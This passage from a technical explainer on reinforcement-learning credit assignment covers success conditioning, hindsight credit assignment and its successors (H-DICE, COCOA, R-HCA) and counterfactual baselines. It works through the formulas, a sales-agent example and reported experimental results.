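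Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER would blend very different behaviors that have the same average return. Their policy takes as input a learned summary of the rest of the run. Training penalizes any information in the summary about a reward or next state that the history and latest action did not already determine. To act, the agent samples many summaries, estimates the return for each, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy achieves the estimated return if its summaries contain none of the penalized information, and they report much better results than Decision Transformer where rewards and transitions are highly random.

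### What imitating success optimizes

The simplest hindsight method is to keep the runs that succeeded and imitate them, as language model developers routinely do when they sample many answers and fine-tune on the correct ones. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that this method is safer than the failures above suggest, provided that success is a fixed yes-or-no event.

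Let $\pi_0$ be the behavior policy. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ are success probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the policy that exactly imitates successful runs:

$$\pi_+(a|s) = \pi_0(a|s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \pi_0(a|s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right).$$

The factor $Q/V$ is the hindsight ratio for the outcome "success". Lucky successes cause no problem here, because a bad action succeeds less often than a good one, which gives it a lower ratio.

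How much the new policy gains depends on what Russo calls *action-influence*, which measures how widely the success probability varies with the choice of action, relative to its average:

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}\,[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}.$$

The average advantage of the new policy's actions is $\sum_a \pi_0 A + \sum_a \pi_0 A^2 / V$. The first sum is zero because advantages average to zero under the old policy, and the second equals $V\mathcal{I}$. So if the agent uses the new policy for one step and then goes back to the old one, its chance of success rises by exactly the fraction $\mathcal{I}$. Since $\mathcal{I}$ isn't negative in any state, using the new policy at every later step as well can't reduce this gain, so the success rate from each state rises by at least the fraction $\mathcal{I}$.

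The same policy also solves a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods, the family to which PPO belongs, look for the largest gain available without moving too far from the old policy. Success conditioning maximizes the predicted gain subject to

$$\sum_s d_+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big) \;\le\; \sum_s d_+(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s),$$

where $d_+(s)$ is the average number of visits that successful runs make to state $s$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $(\pi/\pi_0 - 1)^2$ over the old policy's actions. In PPO someone has to choose how far the policy may move, but here the data fix the limit. The limit is also strict about rare actions. If the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 times and the permitted distance is 1, the new policy can take it about 1% of the time. Under the more common KL divergence, measured from the new policy to the old, it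 could take that action about 16% of the time.

At every state, the relative gain, the distance moved and the action-influence are equal. Success conditioning can therefore fail only by barely changing the policy. Russo's example is a choice between two slot-machine arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The table compares this example with the sales agent from the first section, which sends standard and tailored proposals equally often.

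| | Slot machine | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of the two actions | 49.5% and 50.5% | 1% and 3% |
| Action-influence | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| New probability of the better action | 50.5% | 75% |
| Success rate before and after | 50% → 50.005% | 2% → 2.5% |
| Best possible success rate | 50.5% | 3% |

For the proposals, each success rate lies 1 percentage point from the average of 2%, so the action-influence is $(0.01/0.02)^2 = 0.25$. One round of exact success conditioning closes half the gap to the best policy. On the slot machine it closes 1% of the gap, even though successes there are 25 times as common. The share closed depends on how much the success rates differ relative to their average, and tripling a small chance is a large relative difference. With exact probabilities, five rounds would raise the probability of choosing the tailored proposal above 99%, while the better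 arm would need about 230 rounds.

Russo's result also changes how to interpret the earlier counterexample. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare the policy with the best one and present it as a failure, since it succeeded 50% of the time when 90% was possible. Russo compares it with the behavior policy it started from, which succeeded only 18% of the time, and both descriptions are correct. Success conditioning reliably improves a policy, but it is a poor way to find the best one in a single step.

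The guarantee holds only when the conditioning is exact, as it would be with unlimited data. With only a handful of signed contracts, the shares of standard and tailored proposals among them could easily make the worse kind look better. Luck also causes a problem in long runs, because successful runs pass through states they reached partly by luck, and a policy that copies their actions "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it. A network trained on those runs may therefore have been trained on states that it will seldom see. This problem doesn't arise when a language model writes an answer without outside input, because each token leads to exactly one next state. The method also doesn't force the agent to explore, so the new policy will never take an action that the old one never took.

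### When the definition of success moves

Many tasks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and a common shortcut is to count every run above some threshold as a success. Russo compares this with a conversion that keeps the guarantee: scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and label each run a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. Maximizing the success rate is then the same as maximizing the average return. A threshold changes the objective, and the gain at any state changes with it:

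$$\frac{\text{gain with threshold}}{\text{gain with faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}} \times \mathrm{Corr}\big(A, \tilde{A}\big),$$

where the tildes mark quantities computed with the threshold. A threshold can increase action-influence by separating the actions more sharply, but the correlation between the two advantages may fall, even below zero.

Both effects show up in the earlier choice between a sure 1 and the losing gamble, if the behavior policy picks each half the time:

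| What counts as success | New probability of the sure payment | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| (behavior policy) | 50% | −0.15 |
| Faithful labels | 81% | 0.56 |
| Return above 0 | 91% | 0.79 |
| Return above 1 | 0% | −1.30 |

A threshold of 0 gives better results than the faithful labels, but a threshold of 1 leaves only the lucky gambles and makes the policy much worse than before. Russo finds the same pattern with 100 slot-machine arms, where one arm reliably pays about 0.9 and the others average 0.5 but vary between extremes. Moderately high thresholds select the reliable arm, while very high ones favor the most volatile arms and make the gain negative.

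Choosing the goal after the run also loses Russo's guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data. HER estimates how often an action reaches a goal, but its relabeled copies leave out the failures needed for this estimate. Imitating relabeled runs, as in goal-conditioned supervised learning, avoids estimating values but changes the policy used for comparison, because the data for one goal come partly from runs in which the agent was pursuing another.

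Suppose action $a$ leads to place X 60% of the time and to place Y otherwise, while action $b$ leads to Y 60% of the time and to X otherwise. An agent does best by taking $a$ when told to reach X and $b$ when told to reach Y, which succeeds 60% of the time. If an agent does this and pursues both goals equally often, 60% of the runs that end at X will have used $a$ and 40% will have used $b$. A policy that imitates those runs will reach X only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time. Training only on runs in which the agent was told to reach X and did so would keep the success rate at 60%, because the agent took $a$ in all of them.

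## How does hindsight credit assignment measure an action's part in an outcome?

Success conditioning uses the probability of each action given success as the new policy. Hindsight credit assignment (HCA) instead compares that probability with the one the policy gave the action beforehand to determine how much credit the action gets.

Harutyunyan and colleagues at DeepMind designed hindsight credit assignment to address four faults described in the first section: noisy Monte Carlo averages, bootstrapping that fails when states look alike, credit that favors recent actions, and runs that add nothing to the estimates for actions the agent didn't take.

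Suppose an agent walks down a long corridor to an exit, although a side door where it started leads straight there. An ordinary method credits the steps down the corridor, especially the last ones, and learns nothing about the side door. Hindsight credit assignment can credit the side door from the same run if agents that reached the exit in earlier runs often used that door.

### The hindsight ratio

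Let the agent start in state $s$ and follow its policy $\pi$. The state-conditional hindsight distribution is the probability that its first action was $a$, given that it was in state $y$ after $k$ steps:

$$h_k(a|s,y) = P(A_0 = a \mid S_0 = s,\, S_k = y).$$

In other words, it is the share of runs that began with $a$, among all runs from $s$ that are in $y$ at step $k$. Bayes' rule connects this share to ordinary forward probabilities:

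$$h_k(a|s,y) = \frac{\pi(a|s)\,P(S_k = y \mid s,a)}{P(S_k = y \mid s)}.$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi(a|s)$ gives the hindsight ratio:

$$\frac{h_k(a|s,y)}{\pi(a|s)} = \frac{P(S_k = y \mid s,a)}{P(S_k = y \mid s)}.$$

The left side conditions on the outcome, and the right side conditions on the action. The ratio is 1 when $y$ is as likely after $a$ as it is on average, above 1 when $a$ makes $y$ more likely, and below 1 when $a$ makes it less likely. If no other action can lead to $y$, the ratio reaches its maximum of $1/\pi(a|s)$. *GraphHCA* (2026), a method for language-model agents, starts from the same identity with success as the outcome.

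The sales agent sends tailored proposals (B) half the time and standard ones (A) the other half. The outcome, a signed contract, follows 3% of tailored proposals and 1% of standard ones, which is 2% of all proposals. Given a contract, the probability that the agent sent a tailored proposal is $0.5 \times 0.03 / 0.02 = 0.75$, and the probability that it sent a standard one is 0.25. Dividing each by the 0.5 probability of sending that type gives the hindsight ratio, which is $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$ for B and $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ for A.

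The ratio for B is 1.5, even though tailored proposals succeed three times as often as standard ones, because the denominator is the success rate under the agent's usual mix of actions, and half of that mix is already B. If the agent learns to send tailored proposals 90% of the time, its overall success rate rises to 2.8% and the ratio for B falls to 1.07, although the proposals are no worse than before. A hindsight ratio, like an advantage, is therefore relative to a particular policy.

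The ratio measures the effect of the proposal only because the policy picks the type at random. If salespeople sent tailored proposals mainly to the keenest customers, and the state didn't show who was keen, B would account for more of the contracts even if tailoring had no effect.

### Crediting actions the agent did not take

The first theorem of Harutyunyan and colleagues rewrites the action value in terms of this ratio. For any action with a nonzero probability under the policy,

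$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a|s,S_k)}{\pi(a|s)}\, R_k\Big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward and $R_k$ is the reward the agent receives in state $S_k$. The immediate reward stands apart because it depends directly on the action, and the agent's current state contains no evidence about what it will do next.

The expectation covers all runs that start in $s$, whichever action the agent took first, while the usual definition of $Q(s,a)$ averages only over runs that began with $a$. The ratio corrects for this by weighting each later state by how many times as often it would have occurred if every run had begun with $a$. One run can therefore update the estimated value of every action available in $s$. When a customer signs after a standard proposal, the contract counts as 0.5 toward the value of A and as 1.5 toward the value of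 B, although the agent never sent that customer a tailored proposal.

Subtracting the value of the state gives the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) - r_\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \Big(\frac{h_k(a|s,S_k)}{\pi(a|s)} - 1\Big) \gamma^k R_k\Big],$$

where $r_\pi(s)$ is the average immediate reward under the policy. Whenever the ratio is 1, the term in parentheses is zero and the reward drops out. Suppose the sales agent also receives a large random bonus each month that has nothing to do with its proposals. In a Monte Carlo estimate those bonuses add noise to the value of both actions. Here they disappear, because the states in which they arrive are equally likely after A and B.

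If the hindsight probabilities are exact, this can help even without any bonuses. Every contract then moves the policy toward B by the same amount, whichever proposal won it, and the variance of a single update is about a quarter of that of REINFORCE.

But the agent has to estimate those probabilities. Suppose it sends 500 proposals of each type and wins 20 contracts, 15 of them with tailored proposals. Counting gives a hindsight probability of 15/20 and a ratio of 1.5, so the estimated value of B is $0.02 \times 1.5 = 0.03$. Averaging the results of the 500 tailored proposals gives $15/500$, also 0.03. In a one-step problem like this, a ratio counted from the same data adds nothing. The method can do better only by removing irrelevant rewards or by learning ratios that carry over from one situation to another.

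Harutyunyan and colleagues compare their approach to the simulation of rare events, where statisticians sample from a distribution that makes the event more common and then correct for the change. HCA makes a similar correction, but it only reweights runs the agent has already collected, so it doesn't produce any more contracts.

### Conditioning on the return

The second form of HCA replaces the later state with the return. Let $h_z(a|s,z)$ be the probability that the first action was $a$, given that the run went on to earn a return of $z$. The second theorem states that

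$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[Z\, \frac{\pi(a|s)}{h_z(a|s,Z)} \,\Big|\, s, a\Big],$$

and the advantage follows:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\pi(a|s)}{h_z(a|s,Z)}\Big) Z \,\Big|\, s, a\Big].$$

The ratio is inverted here, and the average covers only runs that began with $a$. This form therefore updates only the action that the agent took. The factor in parentheses is zero if the return was as likely after $a$ as under the policy's usual choices, positive if $a$ made it more likely, and negative if $a$ made it less likely.

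Both forms give the same advantages for the sales agent (without discounting, and with no reward at the moment of sending):

| | Standard (A) | Tailored (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given a contract | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Hindsight ratio | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Advantage, conditioning on states | 0.02 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.01 | 0.02 × (1.5 − 1) = +0.01 |
| Advantage, conditioning on returns | 0.01 × (1 − 0.5/0.25) = −0.01 | 0.03 × (1 − 0.5/0.75) = +0.01 |

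In the last row, a contract gets a weight of +1/3 if it follows a tailored proposal and −1 if it follows a standard one, so the agent becomes less likely to send standard proposals after one succeeds. This is odd for an individual run but correct on average, because a contract is evidence for B whichever proposal came before it. In both forms, the 98% of proposals that fail earn a reward of 0 and so contribute nothing directly to the policy update.

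The second theorem requires that every return that can occur under the policy also be possible after action $a$. The sales agent meets this condition because either proposal can succeed or fail, but many deterministic tasks don't. Suppose one action always gives a return of 1 and another always gives 0.5. Each return then identifies the action with certainty, so $h_z$ is 1 and the weight reduces to $(1 - \pi(a|s))$ times the return. An agent that follows this update stops improving when it picks the better action two thirds of the time, because the weighted returns of the two actions are then equal ($\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5$). The state-conditional form avoids this problem because it requires only that the policy give each action some probability.

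### From formulas to algorithms

The agent learns the hindsight distribution by training a classifier. A network receives a state and a later outcome, and predicts which action the agent took in that state. The correct action comes from the record of the run, and training uses the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error for classifiers. In the sales example, the network would predict which type of proposal a customer who signed had received. With enough examples, its predicted probability for the tailored proposal should approach 75%.

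State-conditional HCA repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy for up to $T$ steps.
2. For every pair of an earlier and a later state in the run, train the classifier to predict the action taken in the earlier one.
3. Train one network to predict the return from each state and another to predict the immediate reward of each action.
4. For every state in the run and every possible action, add up the later rewards, each multiplied by its hindsight ratio. If the run stopped before the task ended, add the estimated value of the last state, also multiplied by its ratio.
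5. Adjust the probabilities of all actions in proportion to these totals.

The time-dependent distribution $h_k$ would need a separate prediction for every delay $k$. The algorithm instead uses a version that gives the probability of $a$ given that the agent reaches $y$ at some later point. This version treats the delay as random, with a fixed chance $\beta$ of continuing for another step. The first theorem still holds exactly if $\beta$ equals the discount $\gamma$.

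Return-conditional HCA is simpler and needs no value function. The agent finishes a run, calculates the return from each step onward, and trains the classifier to predict the action from the state and that return. It then makes the ordinary policy gradient update, with $(1 - \pi/h_z)$ times the return as the weight. This amounts to REINFORCE with the baseline $(\pi/h_z)\,Z$, which varies with the return and so can cancel much of its noise. A baseline that depends on the action would normally bias the update, but Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that this one does not, provided the second theorem applies.

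Harutyunyan and colleagues also argue that the classifier should be easier to train than a model of the environment, because it has to choose among a few actions, whereas a model has to predict entire states. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper was not convinced that this would hold outside toy tasks, especially since the hindsight distribution changes whenever the policy does.

Another reviewer pointed out that a later state might contain a record of the action. Suppose the sales agent's customer file shows which proposal the agent sent. The classifier can then read the action from the file, and a contract won with a standard proposal gets a ratio of 2 for A and 0 for B. The estimates are still right on average, but a run no longer gives any information about the action the agent didn't take. Language-model agents often have this problem because their context includes their earlier actions.

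### Three test problems

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three toy problems, each with a handful of states and designed to expose particular faults. They compared both forms of HCA with a standard policy gradient method that uses a learned value function as its baseline. They used no discounting and averaged the results over 100 independent runs. The agents learned the hindsight distribution and the policy at the same time.

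In the Shortcut task, the agent starts at one end of a chain of five states. In each state, one action jumps straight to the other end, and the other action moves one state along, with a 10% chance of jumping to the end instead. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the end gives a reward of 1. State-conditional HCA switched to the shortcut faster than the standard method. In a second test, the researchers fixed the policy and estimated the shortcut's advantage from 1,000 runs. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, the standard estimate was poor because it had few examples, while the HCA estimate stayed closer to the true value.

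HCA can learn about the shortcut from runs that avoid it. If the agent reaches the next state in the chain, it cannot have taken the shortcut. When the policy chooses both actions equally often, the ratio for that state is 2 for the slow action and 0 for the shortcut, so the penalty for being there counts double against the slow action and not at all against the shortcut.

In the delayed effect task, the agent chooses between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 at the end and the other to a penalty of 1. Before the end, it passes through a series of states that are the same whichever action it chose. These states can give random rewards that average zero. With three states and a standard deviation of 2 for this noise, state-conditional HCA learned best, and it was also the most robust method across different noise levels. Return-conditional HCA did about as well as the standard method.

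Only the state-conditioned form can separate the noise from the result. The final state shows which action the agent took at the start, so its ratio is far from 1, while the ratios for the intermediate states are close to 1. The return adds the noise and the result into a single number. With just one noisy reward of this size, a return of 0.8 is only about 1.5 times as likely after the good action as after the bad one.

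In another version of this task, with five states and no noise, the agents bootstrapped from a value estimate after three steps, in the middle of the stretch of identical-looking states. The standard method failed, as expected, but state-conditional HCA succeeded, which its theory doesn't predict. With exact probabilities, the ratio at that point would be 1 and the agent would have nothing to learn from. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the success to their classifier adapting faster than the policy. When the agent has recently favored the bad action, the classifier's estimate of that action's probability is too high, which happens to push the policy in the right direction. One reviewer of the paper called this explanation "a quirk of the learning dynamics", and the result is weak evidence for the method.

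The **ambiguous bandit** task has a single decision and no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other one. The states pay random rewards that average 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a single reward is weak evidence of which action is better. Both forms of HCA beat the standard method when the agent could see which state it had reached. When the agent could not see the state, return-conditional HCA still beat the standard method but state-conditional HCA lost its advantage, a different order from the delayed-effect task. If both states look the same, the state-conditional ratio is 1 for every action, but a high return is still some evidence that the agent took the better action.

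State-conditional HCA therefore suits tasks in which the agent can observe the consequences of its action but also receives a lot of irrelevant reward. If the agent cannot observe those consequences and the return has relatively little noise, return-conditional HCA is a better fit. Return-conditional HCA also requires choosing how many bins to sort the returns into. The researchers used three bins for the delayed-effect task and ten elsewhere, and found the results sensitive to the number.

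### How well the results hold up

Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, repeated two of these experiments with 1,000 runs each and extended them. On the original shortcut task, a plain policy gradient slightly but consistently beat state-conditional HCA, contrary to the 2019 result. Adding 20 wrong actions to each state widened the gap, even though HCA can update all actions at once and so should benefit from having more of them. Schubert attributes this to the classifier, which has to learn probabilities for every added action before its ratios are useful.

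HCA's advantage under noise held up much better. On the delayed-effect task, HCA was slightly ahead early in training, as in 2019, and its lead grew as the task got harder. In a version with 20 states and 20 wrong actions, the plain policy gradient learned faster without noise, but HCA learned faster when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. At 0.5, the plain policy gradient could no longer solve the task in the available time, while HCA did about as well as before.

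Schubert also found that the public code differs from the 2019 paper. The code multiplies the observed reward by the hindsight ratio for the current state instead of using a network to predict the immediate reward. On his tasks, this worked at least as well as the other variants he tried, and on the shortcut task with many actions, it worked much better than the published formula. Small choices like this may explain some of the differences between the two sets of results.

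None of these tasks resembles a realistic problem. Even the reviewers who liked the idea asked for an experiment beyond toy examples, and according to the conference's summary of the reviews, the paper by Harutyunyan and colleagues had "only limited empirical support". The 2019 experiments do show that the formulas can work in small problems and that the choice between states and returns matters.

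### Time and the hindsight ratio

The hindsight ratio has no penalty for the number of steps between an action and its reward, unlike methods that favor recent actions. It divides the probability of an outcome after one action by the probability of the same outcome under the policy as a whole, with both referring to the same point in time. If picking up a key doubles the chance of standing behind the door a given number of steps later, the ratio is 2 whether that number is 3 or 300.

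The formulas still contain the discount $\gamma^k$ because discounting is part of how the task defines the return. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoided discounting in their experiments by setting $\gamma$ to 1.

Ignoring time can also be a drawback. In the shortcut task every route eventually reaches the end, so the agent can't learn anything about the first action from arriving there unless it accounts for how long it took. When Schubert hand-built a hindsight distribution that gave the fastest action all the credit for reaching the end, the agent found the best policy almost immediately. Training the classifier to give less weight to distant pairs of states also helped, but on the original task HCA then only matched the plain policy gradient.

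Removing the time penalty does not solve the problem of long delays, because the ratio tends to move toward 1 as other events influence the outcome. Suppose that during the six months after a proposal, the company's advertising wins over an extra 9% of customers, whichever proposal they received. Success rates rise to 10% for standard proposals and 12% for tailored ones. The difference is still 2 percentage points, but the share of contracts that follow a tailored proposal falls from 75% to 54.5%. Distinguishing that share from an even split by two standard errors takes about 480 contracts, compared with 16 before.

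The classifier also has more to learn when runs are long, because the number of pairs of earlier and later states grows with the square of the run's length. A run of 64 steps contains more than 2,000 such pairs. Pignatelli and colleagues accordingly list HCA as a method that addresses weak or sparse influence, but not long delays.

If the delay is in calendar time, the policy may have changed before the sales agent's classifier gets its first contract. The 0.5 in the denominator must be the probability the old policy gave to that proposal, so the agent must record that probability when it makes the proposal.

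## Why are hindsight probabilities hard to estimate, and what was tried instead?

The formulas of hindsight credit assignment (HCA) are exact when the agent knows how probable each action was given the outcome. In practice, a classifier has to learn those probabilities from limited data while the policy they depend on keeps changing. The formulas also divide one probability by another, which can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the policy takes an action 1% of the time and the outcome carries no information about it, so the true hindsight ratio is 1. A classifier that estimates 3% is off by two percentage points but triples the action's credit. Return-conditional HCA inverts the ratio, so its errors can become large when the estimate is close to zero. If the policy takes an action half the time and the classifier wrongly puts its hindsight probability at 1%, the inverted ratio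 is 50 and the return gets a weight of −49.

### HCA on Atari games

In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) built state-conditional HCA from neural networks and tried it on Atari games, where it barely learned. The policy could not improve faster than the classifier. Until the classifier finds real connections between actions and later states, it credits rewards to the wrong actions or to none, and training it harder on the few runs available makes it overfit.

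Negative rewards caused a different failure. If the classifier's output doesn't depend on the outcome and exactly matches the policy, the credits of all actions cancel and the policy doesn't change. Small errors in the classifier prevent this cancellation. A positive return then moves the policy toward the classifier's estimate, which does limited harm, but a negative return moves it away until all its probability is on the action the classifier rates least likely.

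Alipov and colleagues made three main changes. They built the policy into the classifier,

$$h(a|s,y) \propto \pi(a|s)\, e^{g(a,s,y)},$$

so that the network only has to learn the correction $g$. Every hindsight ratio starts near 1, and the estimate follows the policy when the policy changes. They also replaced each reward with the temporal-difference error, which averages zero when the value estimates are right, so returns no longer stay negative for long. In one version they capped the hindsight ratio at 3.

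They compared the result with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy gradient method with a learned value function, on 32 games with three training runs each. With or without the cap, HCA did better than A2C on 10 games, about as well on 8 and worse on 12. On the other two, HCA never did better than random play. One of the successes was Carnival, a shooting gallery with many easy targets and a half-hidden windmill worth far more points. Training counted every hit as 1 point, so the windmill barely stood out in the return. HCA still learned to aim at the windmill, while A2C usually shot at the easy targets.

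However, much of the credit the classifier learned was simple. It identified actions taken shortly before a reward and defaulted to the policy's own probabilities for earlier ones. A2C behaves much like this if it ignores everything more than a few steps after an action. On the game StarGunner, A2C with a five-step window did as well as HCA. On BeamRider, A2C did not do as well with any of the four windows tested, so HCA had learned something more in that game. On Breakout, the classifier sometimes made confident errors about actions at every distance, and the policy collapsed without the cap.

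### Hindsight-DICE

*Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) studies the return-conditional form of HCA. In its simplest test, an agent crosses a grid where diamonds add 20 to its return and fires subtract 100, and it learns only the total at the end. HCA with directly computed ratios was highly unstable. Clipping the ratios between 0 and 1 made it more stable but still led to a poor policy.

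Their method, H-DICE, trains a network to output a ratio without dividing by the classifier's estimate. It borrows the technique from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do using data from another. The network $\phi$ minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\phi^2] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\phi],$$

and the minimum lies at $\phi = p/q$. Here $q$ pairs states and returns with actions drawn from the classifier, and $p$ pairs the policy's states and actions with returns drawn uniformly. A further network predicts how likely each return is from each state, and multiplying its output by $\phi$ gives the ratio that H-DICE uses.

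When the reward came only at the end of each episode, H-DICE learned faster and reached higher final scores than PPO and both versions of HCA on two grid worlds, a simulated moon landing and two of four simulated robots. On the other two robots, it did about as well as PPO. Each result averages three training runs.

The ratios that Velu and colleagues report from one square of the grid raise a question about why it worked. Going left from this square leads into fire, and going right leads to a diamond:

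| Final return | Move | Chosen by the policy | Chosen, given the return | Ratio from H-DICE | Inverted ratio by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | Right | 84.5% | 21.0% | 0.139 | 4.019 |
| −100 | Left | 0.2% | 34.9% | 0.139 | 0.006 |
| 69 | Right | 84.5% | 43.4% | 0.014 | 1.949 |
| 69 | Left | 0.2% | 16.3% | 0.015 | 0.013 |

The return is weighted by 1 minus the ratio. With direct division, a return of −100 after going right contributes $(1 - 4.019) \times (-100) = +302$. This makes the agent more likely to go right, which is correct because a return this low is stronger evidence of a step into the fire than of a step right. With H-DICE, both moves contribute −86, so the move toward the diamond is penalized as much as the move into the fire.

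Velu and colleagues note that their default settings keep the ratio between 0 and 1, so the method cannot favor an action after a negative return or discourage one after a positive return. With ratios this small, the weight is always close to 1, so the update is nearly the same as REINFORCE without a baseline. They did not test PPO with plain returns as weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from hindsight.

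The same doubt applies to their findings on the moving target. H-DICE resets its three extra networks after every policy update because their training data came from the previous policy. Yet updating them 50 times less often than the policy barely reduced performance on one of the robots. This may be because old data do little harm or because the ratios themselves matter little. Velu and colleagues also expect H-DICE to struggle when every return is 0 or 1, as it is for the sales agent, because the classifier needs a variety of returns to learn from.

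### Conditioning on the reward instead of the state

In BeamRider, Alipov and colleagues looked at a moment three steps before a shot hit its target. The classifier gave credit to every action that kept the ship still. Moving the ship would not have stopped the hit, but it would have slightly changed the picture on the screen, and the classifier had no way to identify the exploding target as the only part that mattered.

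Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) show in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that state-conditional HCA can become REINFORCE, with all of its variance. This happens when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The later state then identifies each earlier action with certainty, so the hindsight probability is 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others. Camera images and continuous positions come close to this case, because almost any action changes them at least slightly.

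Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), replaces the later state with a *rewarding outcome* $u$, which can be the reward itself or a compact description of the object that produced it. The contribution coefficient is the hindsight ratio minus 1:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(A_t = a \mid S_t = s,\, U = u)}{\pi(a|s)} - 1.$$

It is zero if the agent would have been just as likely to get the reward anyway. With $U_{t+k}$ for the outcome that comes with reward $R_{t+k}$, the estimate of the policy gradient is

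$$\sum_t \Big[ R_t\, \nabla \log \pi(A_t|S_t) + \sum_a \nabla \pi(a|S_t) \sum_{k \ge 1} w(S_t,a,U_{t+k})\, R_{t+k} \Big].$$

The estimator applies the ordinary REINFORCE update to the immediate reward and uses each later reward to adjust the probabilities of all available actions in proportion to their coefficients. The estimate is right on average if the coefficients are exact and $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward.

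If the outcome is the signature, the sales agent can ignore the customer file that records which proposal it sent. Every contract then gets the ratios 1.5 and 0.5 again, and the variance of an update falls to about a quarter of its value with the file.

For a task with one decision and one final reward, Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with exact coefficients, the less information $u$ contains about earlier actions, the lower the variance. Conditioning on the reward alone gives the lowest variance in this family, and REINFORCE gives the highest.

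COCOA was tested on a version of the key-and-door task in which the agent picks up the key at the first step, collects apples of random value on the way, and opens the door 100 steps later. The state shows whether the agent has the key, so HCA assigns credit or blame for every apple to picking up the key. With exact coefficients, HCA did barely better than REINFORCE, while COCOA solved the task almost immediately. COCOA also learned fastest when all methods trained their own networks. As the distance to the door grew, the quality of the other methods' updates fell roughly in proportion, while COCOA's stayed stable.

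Using the reward as the outcome works poorly when two different events give the same reward. When the researchers gave the treasure behind the door the same value as some apples, the classifier could no longer separate them and performance dropped. Using a learned description of the rewarding object instead avoided this. Meulemans and colleagues also warn that the classifier can learn only from recent runs and, when it conditions on the reward, only from steps with a reward, which for the sales agent means 2 proposals in 100.

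### The immediate reward, and where hindsight pays off

In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) built a 50-step task in which only the first action matters and every step before the last gives a random reward. COCOA learned slowly even with exact hindsight probabilities, because its REINFORCE term credited each action with the random reward from the same step.

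R-HCA, the version by Ramesh and colleagues, also applies the hindsight ratio to the immediate reward. In a one-step test, two actions had average rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of a single update was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA. With this much noise, the reward is nearly useless for inferring which action the agent took, so the ratios stay close to 1 and most of the noise cancels. Ramesh and colleagues prove that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's in one-step problems or when the only reward comes at the end, but this does not hold for all problems.

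They also varied delay and noise separately. In a game of catch that lasts 39 steps, the agent steers a paddle for the first few steps, then the paddle freezes until the fruit lands. When the paddle froze after four steps and the rewards in between were very noisy, an ordinary actor-critic method failed almost completely, while R-HCA did well. With a third of the noise, the actor-critic did best at nearly every delay. It also far outperformed all the hindsight methods on a moon-landing task with frequent, informative rewards. In these tests, hindsight helped when long delays and heavy noise occurred together. Ramesh and colleagues still list the moving target as a key unsolved challenge, seven years after the original method.

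### Baselines that use later information

COCOA compares what happens on average after each action. It cannot estimate what would have happened in a particular run if the agent had acted differently with the same chance events. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) tried to make this harder comparison in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

In one example, Alice joins a football game with children she doesn't know. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and wins them the game. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected an even game, the baseline is 0 and all her mistakes get a weight of +1. After the game, however, she knows how good Megan is. If a team with Megan wins 95% of the time, the right baseline is 0.9, and Alice's actions get a weight of only 0.1.

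Megan's skill is a fair thing to include because Alice did not cause it. In general, let $\Phi_t$ be any information from later in the run. Counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) gives the action at step $t$ the weight

$$Z_t - V(S_t, \Phi_t),$$

where $V(S_t, \Phi_t)$ is the average return given both the state and the later information. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the update is right on average if $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action in that state. They also prove that the average squared weight is no larger than with an ordinary baseline. If $\Phi_t$ does depend on the action, the baseline needs a correction factor, the policy's probability divided by the hindsight probability. Using the return itself as $\Phi_t$ gives return-conditional HCA. Requiring independence makes this factor 1, so CCA avoids the division that makes HCA unstable.

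Suppose a good decision earns +1 and a bad one earns −1, the agent makes each half the time, and the market adds a random swing with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the result is $1 + 10^2 = 101$. The agent needs about 400 runs to separate the two decisions by two standard errors. If it can observe the swing and subtract it, the variance falls to 1, and one run of each decision is enough.

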